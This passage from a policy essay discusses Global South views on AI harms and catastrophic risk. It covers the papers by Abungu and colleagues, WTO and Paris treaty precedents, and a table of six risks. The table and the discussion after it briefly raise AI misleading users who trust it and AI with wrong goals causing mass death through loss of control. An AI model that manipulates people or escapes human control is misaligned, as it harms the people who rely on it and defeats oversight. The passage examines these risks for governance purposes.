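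Png also recognises that governments in the South can cause harm themselves. When Kenya's government built a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged it in court, arguing that it violated rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination, which a fairer share of data centres would not have protected.

### Catastrophic risk as a Global South interest

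Abungu, Malonza and Adan object to a different omission. Most researchers who try to prevent an AI catastrophe study the United States, China and Europe, they write, as though nobody else could affect the outcome. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter in four ways:

- **Computing.** Companies may train dangerous models on supercomputers or cloud data centres in these countries. India's national programme had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, four of them among the world's top 500.
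- **Open models.** Developers may adapt a downloadable model until it is as capable, and as risky, as the original. Indian developers contributed 24.2 per cent of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the figures the paper uses, against 14 per cent for Americans.
- **Human feedback.** Developers use workers' judgements to shape how a model behaves, and much of that work takes place in the Global South, where governments can regulate it.
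- **Treaties.** Developing countries have changed international rules before.

Treaty negotiations offer good examples of governments in the Global South shaping international rules. In 2001, while HIV was devastating South Africa and Brazil, African governments and others asked the World Trade Organization to discuss patents and access to medicines. Within months, its members declared that a government could license a cheap generic drug without the patent owner's consent. In 2015, India pressed for the Paris climate agreement to set higher expectations for rich countries than for poor ones, and it does.

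Both cases gave developing countries more room, however, whereas controlling frontier AI would mean accepting limits. The same influence could work against safety. Abungu and his co-authors warn that if governments decide highly capable AI is essential to development, they may support weaker international rules, relax their privacy laws and tolerate cheap data labelling, all of which would make dangerous AI easier to build. The development-first strategies of African governments, and Nigeria's refusal in September 2026 to yield to "paranoia", are close to this scenario. By this reasoning, labour standards also affect catastrophic risk, since decent standards for data workers would remove one way to build such AI cheaply.

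Critics can reply that, in this argument, poor countries matter because they could become loopholes in somebody else's safety plan. The paper's advice to persuade southern policymakers that highly capable AI is dangerous is indeed mostly one-way. Its proposals, such as mandatory risk assessments for developers who adapt the most advanced models, also depend on well-funded regulators, which the three researchers concede most of these countries lack.

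Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) answer the first objection by starting from the interests of people in Global South countries. Their paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It defines highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable tasks at or above human level, names six risks and explains who would be most exposed.

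| Risk | Why it would be worse in the Global South |
|---|---|
| Economic decline | Many economies sell low-cost labour, which foreign companies could replace with AI |
| Deadlier wars | Armed conflict is more frequent, and outside powers already supply drones to the warring sides |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Many countries have recent histories of dictatorship, weak courts and poorly enforced privacy laws |
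| Manipulation | People trust AI more and have had less schooling on average |
| Subordinated cultures | Developers train models largely on Western data and values |
| Mass death caused by AI with the wrong goals | It would be especially unjust, because rich countries receive most of the benefits |

The first five risks are larger versions of harms that people already report, so it is hard to separate present from catastrophic harm. Only the last risk concerns loss of control, and the paper explains why the resulting deaths would be unjust but not why they would be more likely in the Global South. Its case for the Global South to care about powerful AI is therefore stronger than its case for caring about loss of control in particular. The entry on manipulation also makes the optimistic survey results more worrying, because people who readily trust a system are easier for it to mislead.

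The think tank paper recommends acting while companies are still building these systems, because some people would get around national bans on use. They could reach a blocked model through a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. The paper therefore calls on governments to form coalitions to press AI companies and Western states, and to appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically.

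Those expert groups could, in practice, crowd out work on other harms. The paper says that AI expertise and money are scarce in these countries while other priorities are endless. If a ministry with three AI specialists assigns one to the new group, it loses a third of its capacity for other work and may have nobody left to check the insurance model. A defender of the groups would answer that someone who learns to question a frontier company also learns what to ask an insurance contractor, and that the group would study jobs, repression and war as well as runaway AI. That seems plausible for a well-run group, but no ministry has published a comparison.

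### The charge that the rivalry is false

Several of these writers reject the choice between present and catastrophic harm. Png says that northern and southern agendas are not "inherently dichotomous", and Abungu, Malonza and Adan, in their 2023 paper, call AI catastrophe "one of several important concerns". Globethics, a network that runs informal diplomatic talks on AI, centres its report on harms to the Global Majority but covers risks from advanced systems alongside risks from how people use AI. Non-Western experts in the UN's Pulse Check scored loss of control higher than Western ones did, though both groups put it near the bottom. Gilardi concluded from the experiments that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", as he told the University of Zurich.

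Presenting the Global South as uninterested in catastrophic risk is therefore inaccurate and can do damage. An organiser who believes this claim may invite a Nairobi researcher to speak on bias but nobody from Africa to speak on biosecurity.

Some in these regions do see a conflict, including the Global South Alliance, which criticised the summits' narrow focus. But the Alliance did not reject safety. In its reply to the UN, Derechos Digitales' *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), it chose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as one of its four priorities. It explained that for the Global South, trustworthiness must include democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness.

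A frontier laboratory could choose the same priority but take it to mean testing whether AI models help users with pathogens, so organisers would still have to decide which of the two interpretations to fund.
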